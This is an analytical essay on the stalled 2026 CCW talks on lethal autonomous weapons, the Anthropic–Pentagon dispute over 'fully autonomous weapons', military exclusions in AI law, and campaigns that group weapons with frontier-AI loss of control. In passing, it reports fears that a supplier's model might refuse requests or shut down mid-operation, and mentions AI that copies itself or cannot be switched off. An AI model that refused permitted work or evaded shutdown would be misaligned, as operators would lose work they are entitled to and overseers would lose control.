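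The United States wanted a non-binding instrument, arguing that states could revise it as technology and military practice changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. All of these arguments can be disputed, but none depends on how "autonomous" is defined.

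日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, compares the proposals with the decision:

| | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report to the review conference in 2031 | 10 a year |
| The seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
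| Schialer's draft | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument, without prejudging its nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to five with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China abstained. The resolution did not specify a protocol or a treaty, so the 163 votes cannot all be counted as support for binding rules.

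The vote was almost the same as in 2023, when 164 states were in favour and five against, but the opponents had changed. India voted no in 2023 but was not among the five this time, while the United States went from voting for the 2023 resolution to voting against the new one. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 resolution asked for more, but American diplomats probably had not become more confused about autonomous weapons in those three years.

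#### The November conference

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. The final document does not name the states responsible. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the closed-door bargaining. Løvold writes for Lex International and clearly wants a treaty, and he marks some of his claims about Russia as second-hand.

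Schialer's proposal had a clear majority early in the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Some delegations proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone knew what that was, because the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols.

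Overnight, the supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen called for the GGE to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted. Delegates murmured in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

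The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed part of this. He told the news agency AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

#### What the parties decided

The adopted mandate requires the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to LAWS, and how states should implement them. According to 日本時事新聞, the group will consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. It will then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

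The mandate runs for two years. The group will meet for ten days in 2027, starting on 1 March, and ten days in 2028, when it reports to the parties' annual meeting. It must adopt its report by consensus, so any party can block a recommendation for a protocol.

This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which covered only "a set of elements of an instrument". The GGE will now draft the instrument itself. But the parties did not agree to negotiate any instrument, binding or otherwise.

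Estimates of support for a binding instrument are similar. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's mid-conference count. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. According to a Swiss press report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban. The convention has 128 parties.

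The press named the United States and Russia as the main opponents. Washington wanted voluntary norms, while Moscow raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governed the technology. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

### What follows for the argument

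These events suggest that confusion was not the main cause. States had agreed on a characterisation ten weeks earlier, and the mandate still failed. In the last two days, they fought over "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions", words that everyone in the room understood. Russia could hardly have rejected "negotiate" so stubbornly if it had been unsure what the word committed it to.

The solution was the word "elaborate," which could mean more than one thing. It is a normal verb for drafting treaties at the UN. In 2019, on a proposal sponsored by Russia, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty in 2024. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons can therefore read the new mandate as permission to write one, while Russia and the United States can read it as a promise to keep talking. Vague wording had also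 kept the talks going in 2023, and both times it made agreement possible.

The three rival explanations account for the stalled agreement better than confusion does, though not equally well. The consensus rule explains how a few states could block nearly a hundred, and military interests explain fairly well which states did so. Mistrust has less direct support, since neither the American nor the Russian argument at the conference depended on the risk that rivals would cheat. It may matter more for states that kept quiet. Japan, for example, told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that every country with advanced technology should take part. As 日本時事新聞 notes, a protocol that Japan joined and its neighbours did not would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

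But November 2026 is a single case, and more than the vocabulary had changed. Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022, and both armies came to rely heavily on drones. The new US administration was more hostile to international limits than the last. The agreement on terms was also weaker than it looks. The chair and Turkey had put their own readings of the September report on record, and delegations had accepted "human judgement and control" partly because it left them so much room for interpretation. Even so, a firmer agreement seems unlikely to have led to a firmer mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes the same two states objecting earlier to any mention of human control and autonomy as critical issues.

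The conference also shows only that clearing up the terms was not enough in 2026. It might have been enough earlier.

### Did the early years matter?

Conditions for agreement were better in some ways from 2014 to 2021. Fewer armies had invested in autonomous weapons, relations between the great powers were less hostile, and China had said it wanted a protocol. Most states at the 2017 meeting thought a binding instrument was the best option. If delegations had spent that week on target types and time limits instead of on defining autonomy, they might have had something like the rolling text years sooner.

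Even with a clear definition, a binding protocol was probably out of reach. In 2017 the United States rejected a treaty and declined to support the political declaration that France and Germany had proposed. Russia wanted "little steps", and in 2018 it got the number of meeting days for 2019 reduced. Any one of these positions would have stopped a protocol, and a clear definition would not have addressed any of them. On the other side of the debate, Cuba had concerns about the declaration, and Zambia had reservations about its substance.

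The 2021 review conference produced another weak mandate, although 68 states had joined a call at the UN for action. UNA-UK, an association that supports the UN's work, thought afterwards that a process outside the CCW had become likely and was the only way to make real progress. Five years later, supporters were still asking for action in the same building.

The confusion may have done more damage outside the CCW. A treaty among willing states needs a large group of middle powers, and in 2017 several that might have joined, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were not willing. France and Germany called a ban premature because the weapons did not exist, which was true only under their own definitions. That reason lost its force once states had separated the definition from the question of a ban, and by 2024 France supported a two-tier instrument. The war in Ukraine, the spread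 of loitering munitions or other factors may also have contributed to the change, and only the French foreign and defence ministries' own papers could show how much the definition mattered. Still, the most plausible way the confusion could have delayed agreement by years is through its effect on France and Germany, rather than on the United States and Russia.

Even if this account is right, we still have to explain why no state started separate treaty talks on autonomous weapons, as Norway did on cluster munitions. In November 2006 the CCW's third review conference refused a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions and offered more expert talks on how existing law applied. The states that had asked for the mandate included Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, which are also four of the seven states behind the October 2026 proposal. Norway immediately announced that it would hold its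 own talks. Willing states adopted a treaty eighteen months later, having started without a definition or the great powers.

No government has opened treaty talks of its own on autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban have stayed in the CCW because the large military powers are there and because each vague mandate has left room for hope. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. But the new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028, because the GGE can still recommend a protocol.

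## General-purpose models and the phrase "fully autonomous weapons"

While delegates in Geneva were finishing a text that leaves out AI, the US military was in a dispute over autonomous weapons with Anthropic, an American company that sells Claude, one of the most capable AI models in the world. Claude is a large language model trained on huge amounts of text, and it can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks using other programs. Because the same model can work on a legal brief or an intelligence report, it is far closer to general AI than the software in any weapon the GGE had discussed.

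### What each side asked for

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Under Anthropic's terms, as described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, was negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform that gives three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

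The Department of War (2026) made this demand general policy in a memorandum that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. The department gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every AI services contract. It also told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning a model that does not quite do what people intend.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Michael called the company's limits "just not workable" and wrote that his department saw no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web (2026). Yet the department's Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. On 15 February Amodei replied that some of his company's intent may have "gotten lost in the back and forth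 on legal language", in an email that Internal Tech Emails published under the title *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon*.

Nine days later Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the department would either exclude the company as a supply-chain risk or use an emergency law to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

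The two sides disagreed mainly about who could set limits on the military, and less about what it was doing. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and Amodei said the two exceptions had not held up the military's use of Claude. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the department's case well, arguing that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic denied ever asking for a role in operational decisions. Michael based the accusation on a December 2025 meeting where, he said, the company's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception.

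### Two laws and two courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. On 3 March he formalised the designation under two laws that Congress had written with sabotage by hostile actors in mind. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March to say "I think we are very close here".

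The company challenged each designation in a different court, with conflicting results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, while noting that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

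The second designation therefore still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

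In part of its case, the government repeated the GGE's earlier confusion about machines that learn. In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company might disable it during a war. Judge Lin found no evidence for either claim. A Claude model does not change after it is deployed, and Anthropic cannot see how the military uses it, change it or switch it off. The company can only train a new model to replace it, which the department tests before use. The limits on weapons and surveillance were terms in a contract and were not enforced by software.

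The worry that a model will refuse requests is more reasonable, because a company can train refusals into it before delivery. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency. A government lawyer told the appeals court that the software might contain "red line" restrictions unknown to the military, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing should find most such refusals, though perhaps not all. But any supplier's model has this problem, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI.

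### What "fully autonomous" could mean

The parties and the press used at least three names for what Anthropic had refused. The contract wording was "lethal autonomous warfare", which the appeals judges also used in an April order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" in his public statement. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses (military jargon for physical force).

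The terms "kinetic uses," "autonomous warfare" and "fully autonomous weapons" cover different things. A ban on kinetic uses would stop a gunner from using Claude's advice to aim a missile that he fires himself. "Autonomous warfare" might include software that plans a strike and orders human pilots to carry it out, even though none of the aircraft is autonomous. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" probably covers neither case.

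In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack targets automatically, with humans "out of the loop entirely". He contrasted them with "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine", which he called vital to the defence of democracy.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists the three categories in Directive 3000.09: autonomous, operator-supervised (a person watches and can stop the weapon) and semi-autonomous. The directive has no "fully" or "partially" autonomous category. The report treats "full autonomy" as another name for the autonomous category, which is probably what Amodei meant.

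But the word "entirely" is ambiguous. If the crew that launches a Harpy counts as being in the loop, hardly any weapon is fully autonomous, and the company refused almost nothing. If only what happens after launch matters, the Harpy is fully autonomous. The contrast with Ukraine is also hard to apply. Some Ukrainian drones can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. If the pilot had already picked the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the directive. If the drone picks a target from a stored library, it is autonomous under the directive, yet it seems to be the sort of weapon Amodei called partially autonomous and vital. On that reading, his red line covered fewer weapons than the Pentagon's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

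Michael Horowitz, whose survey experiments tested American opinion of these weapons, later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that Anthropic did everybody a disservice by using the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", "because nobody knows what they mean". Other people then repeated the phrase because Anthropic had used it. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Amodei had offered a definition, but that definition does not specify when a person counts as in the loop, and the contract used different words.

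### Reasons about the model and reasons about the weapon

Horowitz did not dispute the substance of Anthropic's position, which he summed up as "LLMs aren't right for this". Amodei defended the position by arguing that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, so a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He also argued that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained soldiers do. He did not reject them in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

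Only the second reason is about autonomy. The first is about language models and does not apply to a Harpy, which homes in on radar signals without one. A company could consistently approve of the Harpy and still refuse to let Claude choose its targets. The first reason also applies beyond autonomous weapons, because a model too unreliable to attack by itself may also give bad advice to the officer who decides. A limit written for this problem might have banned using Claude to select or engage a target unless a person checks each one. That would have been clearer than "fully autonomous weapons," a phrase campaigners had used since 2012 for weapons regardless of their technology.

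According to Horowitz, the Pentagon was not putting language models into autonomous weapons or discussing it. In April the Congressional Research Service likewise found no public evidence of any frontier model in such a weapon. Horowitz doubted that one could pass the department's review, partly because nobody has settled how to test a language model for that use. Models have improved quickly since he spoke, so they may become reliable before anyone settles how to test them. The department's January memorandum makes testing harder because it calls for the latest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release.

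Horowitz also saw some merit in a simpler distinction between models that run in a data centre and models that run on the weapon. A drone that searches for targets on its own generally has no data link, so a model that runs only in a data centre cannot guide it. The distinction works less well for supervised weapons. A ship's gun can stay connected to computers elsewhere while it selects its own targets, and a remote model could choose a drone's target just before launch.

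### The dispute over the directive

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that after the February ultimatum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09, which governs the approval of autonomous weapons, within 90 days. American law does not forbid these weapons, and the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, so a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" accepts limits that its customer partly controls. The Pentagon has to tell Congress's defence committees about a change within 30 days. Horowitz thinks less depends on the directive than people suppose, because it covers how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while the law of war and separate rules on force govern each decision to attack.

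Just Security wanted the Pentagon to clarify its definitions without replacing them. Its best example concerns the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may still treat them as the group the commander selected and hunt them one by one. If it may, a weapon can search a valley for tanks and still be classified as semi-autonomous. It would be sensible for the permission to lapse when the group breaks up.

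The term "agentic warfare," used by the company Scale AI, fits the directive even less well. It refers to the use of AI agents that plan and carry out several steps in a row and propose courses of action to commanders. The directive's categories describe weapons, and such an agent may not be part of any weapon.

*Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026), a paper from the National Defense University, criticises military documents for mixing up "automatic", "remote" and "autonomous". It sensibly recommends saying which parts of a system are autonomous instead of applying the word to the whole platform. But its own definition requires an autonomous system to adapt and produce responses that nobody explicitly programmed, and it calls machine learning and AI "central" to this. It classes automated missile-defence interceptors as automatic. This is close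 to the old British distinction, and it would probably make Phalanx automatic too, although the directive classes it as autonomous. If the Pentagon adopted the definition, its official documents could classify the same gun in two different ways.

### What the models do

The publicly described military uses of general-purpose models are mostly office work, although some are close to the fighting. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That could mean translating a document or proposing a target, and the difference matters a great deal in deciding which rules apply.

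American forces have also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran but said that people made the final decisions, Fox News reports in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. According to Just Security, AI in that war automated or advised on steps before and after anyone fired a weapon. Horowitz says that Maven may also give commanders increasingly specific recommendations. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that the department planned to add Grok, another commercial language model, to its classified and unclassified networks. Agent Network, a project in Hegseth's memorandum, is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

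The software that steers drones is usually much narrower than the general models used for information and planning. In June 2025 Ukrainian operators attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters that could keep flying and pick out targets with onboard image recognition if they lost the radio link, though the operators chose the final targets on their screens. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator at all. Just Security attributes these abilities to sensors, onboard software and computer vision, not to language models.

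### One strike, step by step

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy enemy rocket launchers. A language model reads intercepted messages, patrol reports and descriptions of drone footage, and lists twelve probable launchers with reasons for each. An officer checks the list and approves eight. Eight drones then each fly themselves to one approved launcher, steering around trees and jammers, and hit it.

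| Step | Kind of AI | Autonomy | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model proposes twelve targets | General-purpose | None over a weapon, since nothing happens until the officer acts | The supplier's contract and voluntary principles on military AI; Directive 3000.09 does not clearly apply |
| The officer approves eight | None | None | Humanitarian law, including the duties to verify targets and to weigh civilian harm |
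| Each drone flies to its launcher and strikes | Narrow | Over navigation and homing, but not over the choice of target | Legal review of the weapon and the directive's rules for semi-autonomous weapons |

The drones fall outside the GGE's characterisation of LAWS because a person chose the specific launchers. They are not "fully autonomous weapons" in Amodei's sense either.

The old distinction between autonomy and AI is still useful here. If the brigade replaces the language model with a human analyst, the status of the drones stays the same. If it keeps the model but tells the drones to attack any launcher within ten kilometres, they become autonomous weapons under the directive and LAWS under the GGE's characterisation, even though the amount of intelligence in the system has hardly changed. A rule against weapons that choose their own targets would cover this second change, while a ban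 on language models in weapons would not.

The distinction becomes weaker if the brigade connects the steps, so that the software sends each proposal straight to a drone unless the officer objects within 30 seconds. The drone is the same as before, but the language model now makes the selection, perhaps in a building far away. Under the GGE's phrase "operating together", the model, the network and the drones might count as a single autonomous weapon. The directive would presumably treat the combination as operator-supervised. It is hard to say whether it would be fully autonomous under Amodei's wording, because an officer who can object is not out of the loop "entirely".

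Delegates argued in 2025 over the word "identify", which some of them took to mean working out what to look for. A general model can also do part of that job. A classifier trained on launchers can only find launchers, but a language model might read reports and suggest that a certain kind of van is carrying the rockets. An officer could then load pictures of the van into the drones. The drones stay simple, and because the definitions of autonomous weapons apply only to the weapon, they do not cover the planning software that suggested what to look for.

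The classification also doesn't depend on how carefully the officer reads. Horowitz worries less about drones than about senior commanders who trust AI tools too much, since they may not be subject to the training and procedures that soldiers in the field have to follow. Schneider gave him an example from using Claude's programming tool, which asked for permission before each action. He kept approving until he looked up how to stop the questions and found a setting that approves everything. He said it had been "totally fine so far". If the officer in the brigade did the same, the drones would become part of an autonomous weapon when he changed the setting, although he might have stopped checking the targets weeks earlier.

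## What carried over into frontier AI governance

An officer who directs drones with a target list written by a language model, and who stops checking that list, is using two technologies under different rules. The CCW's expert group deals with the drones. The language model is a commercial product, and the new laws on such products mostly exclude military use. If the confusion in Geneva has carried over into frontier AI governance, it may show up at this legal boundary. It may also have spread through campaigns that grouped killer robots with runaway AI, or through proposals for an AI treaty that borrow from the CCW.

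### Military exclusions in AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The act's *Recital 24* justifies this exclusion on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. European lawmakers thus left AI weapons to the body of law that the CCW is supposed to develop, although the CCW had by then discussed autonomous weapons for ten years without adding a rule.

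The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on how capable or autonomous it is. An army's payroll software and a drone that hunts tanks are both exempt. If a firm sells the same program to the army and the police, the Act covers the program but not the army's use of it.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in Vilnius that September. Two of its three exclusions concern security, and the other covers most research on systems not yet available for use. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is excluded without conditions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on an international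 law blog, calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption", though that describes the defence clause better. The defence clause nearly repeats a sentence in the organisation's founding statute of 1949, so confusion about autonomous weapons is not needed to explain it.

Both European texts use the word "autonomy" in their definitions of AI. Under the Act, an AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. Here autonomy means only that software does some of its work without people, as a spam filter does, which is a very different threshold from the one in the weapons talks. The wording follows a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and there is no sign that it came from the Geneva talks.

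In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts report once a year, and an annual Global Dialogue in which governments, companies and campaigners discuss AI governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which states adopted without a vote that August, limits the work of both to "the non-military domain". The limit was a late addition, which negotiators made explicit in the draft of 24 June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In that draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the limit applied only to the resolution itself, while the August version applies it to everything the panel and the dialogue do. Neither version records who asked for the change.

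Eight months earlier, states had drawn the same line between military and civilian AI in the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). They excluded civilian AI from it and asked the secretary-general for a report on military AI with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The UN therefore treats autonomous weapons, other military AI and civilian AI separately. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the separation between military and civilian AI at the UN as clear.

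### One model in four uses

A general-purpose model can have uses that fall under different rules. The table shows which of these bodies and laws cover each of four uses of a single model.

| Use of the model | EU AI Act | UN panel and dialogue | UN resolutions on military AI | CCW expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells it to the public in Europe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A hospital uses it to sort patients' letters | Yes | Yes | No | No |
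| An army uses it to propose targets to an officer | No | No | Yes, but without binding rules | No |
| An army lets it send targets straight to drones | No | No | Not the focus | Probably |

Every use of the model falls under some heading, though coverage is weak in the third row. Humanitarian law applies there, but no international body has rules for such software or can ask an army how it tested the software. Governments also seem to have thought about it less. Bruun and colleagues count 73 states that sent the secretary-general their views on autonomous weapons in 2024, and 31 that sent views on other military AI in 2025.

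The first row helps the third somewhat. If a company tests a model before selling it to civilians and the army buys the same one, the army's model has been tested too. But the company may instead train a version for one defence ministry that refuses fewer requests. The Act's exclusion mentions "AI systems", while separate duties apply to the makers of general-purpose "models", so a lawyer could argue that those duties still apply after a military sale. This inference from the wording looks weaker for a version that no civilian can buy. Anthropic had put its limits on military use into a contract because no law contained them.

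Systems also move from military to civilian use. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify pointed out in an interview for *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that the Act applies to a military system as soon as somebody uses it for civilian purposes, even briefly. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi replied that this is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or trained the model. Gambula disputed that military AI is ungoverned, saying that defence procurement and certification standards are mandatory in practice. He may be right, but outsiders can seldom check. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey partly because armed forces often use unpublished rules, whose absence from the record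 "cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

The EU's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 names defence as one of 11 priority sectors for using AI. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's practice of governing military and civilian AI separately. The EU now promotes military AI through its industrial policy while excluding it from its safety law.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, noticed that definitions requiring "full autonomy" or "superhuman learning" exclude most of the systems armies already use. They tried to fill this gap with a new category, which covers systems that cannot work without machine learning or similar AI methods and whose AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, "with or without human oversight". Their examples include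 Lavender, Maven and Defense Llama, a military product based on Meta's openly available Llama model.

This is a sensible description of the software in the table's third row, but the proposal calls the category "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems". Lavender gives lists of names to officers, so it is neither autonomous in the Geneva sense nor a weapon. The Harpy is both, but it falls outside the category because its tracking is too simple. The proposal would regulate the right systems under a name that brings back the old confusion. A delegate who heard only the name could reasonably assume the CCW was already dealing with them.

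Defence exclusions follow from who has power over defence, and governments would probably have insisted on them even if the term "killer robot" had never existed, so the confusion does not seem to have caused the legal split. The split does make the confusion more harmful, because people who wrongly believe that the CCW handles "military AI" will not notice that most of it has no binding rules.

### Killer robots and runaway AI on one list

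In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including scientists at the leading AI companies and ten Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which calls for international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. The four-paragraph statement warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, and AI that could "soon far surpass human capabilities", but does not mention weapons. It asks governments for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026.

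The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that the red lines campaign's suggestions included bans on giving AI command of nuclear arsenals or "any kind of lethal autonomous weapons system". Read literally, the second ban would cover Phalanx, which few campaigners have ever wanted to ban. However, the organisers sorted their examples into two groups. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, one group covers what people do with AI, such as using it in lethal weapons or to impersonate someone, and the other covers what AI systems do. On the campaign's website, the second group includes AI that copies itself without permission and AI that nobody can switch off after people have lost control of it. China had named the lack of an off switch as one of the five features of LAWS in 2018.

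The signatories also warned that it would become "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control". The phrase "meaningful human control" was also used in the Geneva weapons talks, where it referred to a commander's control over an attack. In the letter it refers to humanity's control over its most advanced software. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, traces how the phrase grew from a campaigners' tool for the autonomous weapons talks into a central idea for all military AI. He thinks states should examine other new terms as closely as they examined this one. Nobody has documented that the phrase passed from military AI into the red lines letter. The drafters may have borrowed it or arrived at the same wording independently.

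"Loss of control" has the same double meaning. In the secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI, states worried about losing human control over the use of force. In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps companies comply with the Act, loss of control means that people can no longer "control, modify or shut down a model". It is one of four risks that developers must assess by default, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Autonomous weapons are not among the four, and the texts with legal force typically keep the two dangers apart.

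Political speeches often discuss autonomous weapons and general AI together. Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. In one speech there, the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 against LAWS that function without human control and welcomed the idea of a UN agency for AI modelled on bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The United States convened a second meeting in 2024 and South Korea a third in September 2025. At the third, Bruun and colleagues report, states discussed both misuse and the loss of human control, and South Korea launched a report on responsible military AI. These were open debates not intended to produce decisions, so combining the two subjects had no direct effect on any rule.

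The international summits show a similar pattern. Britain began them in 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, some states also adopted a declaration, separate from the summit's main text, on keeping human control over weapons that use AI.

The Future of Life Institute had good reason to address autonomous weapons and advanced AI together, since it organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons and its founders worried about advanced AI from the start. But its Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, does not mention weapons. The signatories, including Stuart Russell, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. They listed extinction, loss of freedom and national security among their concerns.

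There is some case for treating the dangers of autonomous weapons and frontier AI together. In both, people hand a decision to a machine and may be unable to take it back. The two also overlap in nuclear command, where a mistaken warning from an AI adviser could start a war even if a person makes the decision to launch. But they need different remedies, because a complete ban on LAWS would do nothing about a model that copies itself onto other computers, and the strictest supervision of frontier models would not stop a swarm of hobby drones that attacks anything warm.

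A combined treaty would also face opposition from the opponents of each of its parts. Russia and the United States rejected binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, and if a red lines agreement were a single package, their objection to one item could block the rest. The campaign's two groups would at least let governments agree on each separately. This is a prediction, since governments have not negotiated such a package. No government is known to have refused a rule on frontier AI because it confused frontier AI with autonomous weapons.

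In August 2026, the UN and the ICRC applied the phrase "moral red line" only to the "autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. That line is much easier to apply than one against "any kind" of LAWS, because an engineer can check whether a weapon's target profile describes people.

### Borrowing from the CCW

Some people who fear advanced AI have supported limits on autonomous weapons because they think agreeing on such limits would give governments practice and a precedent for regulating general AI. In a discussion under *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that the precedent would matter less if general AI came mainly from private companies. So far, companies have built the most capable models.

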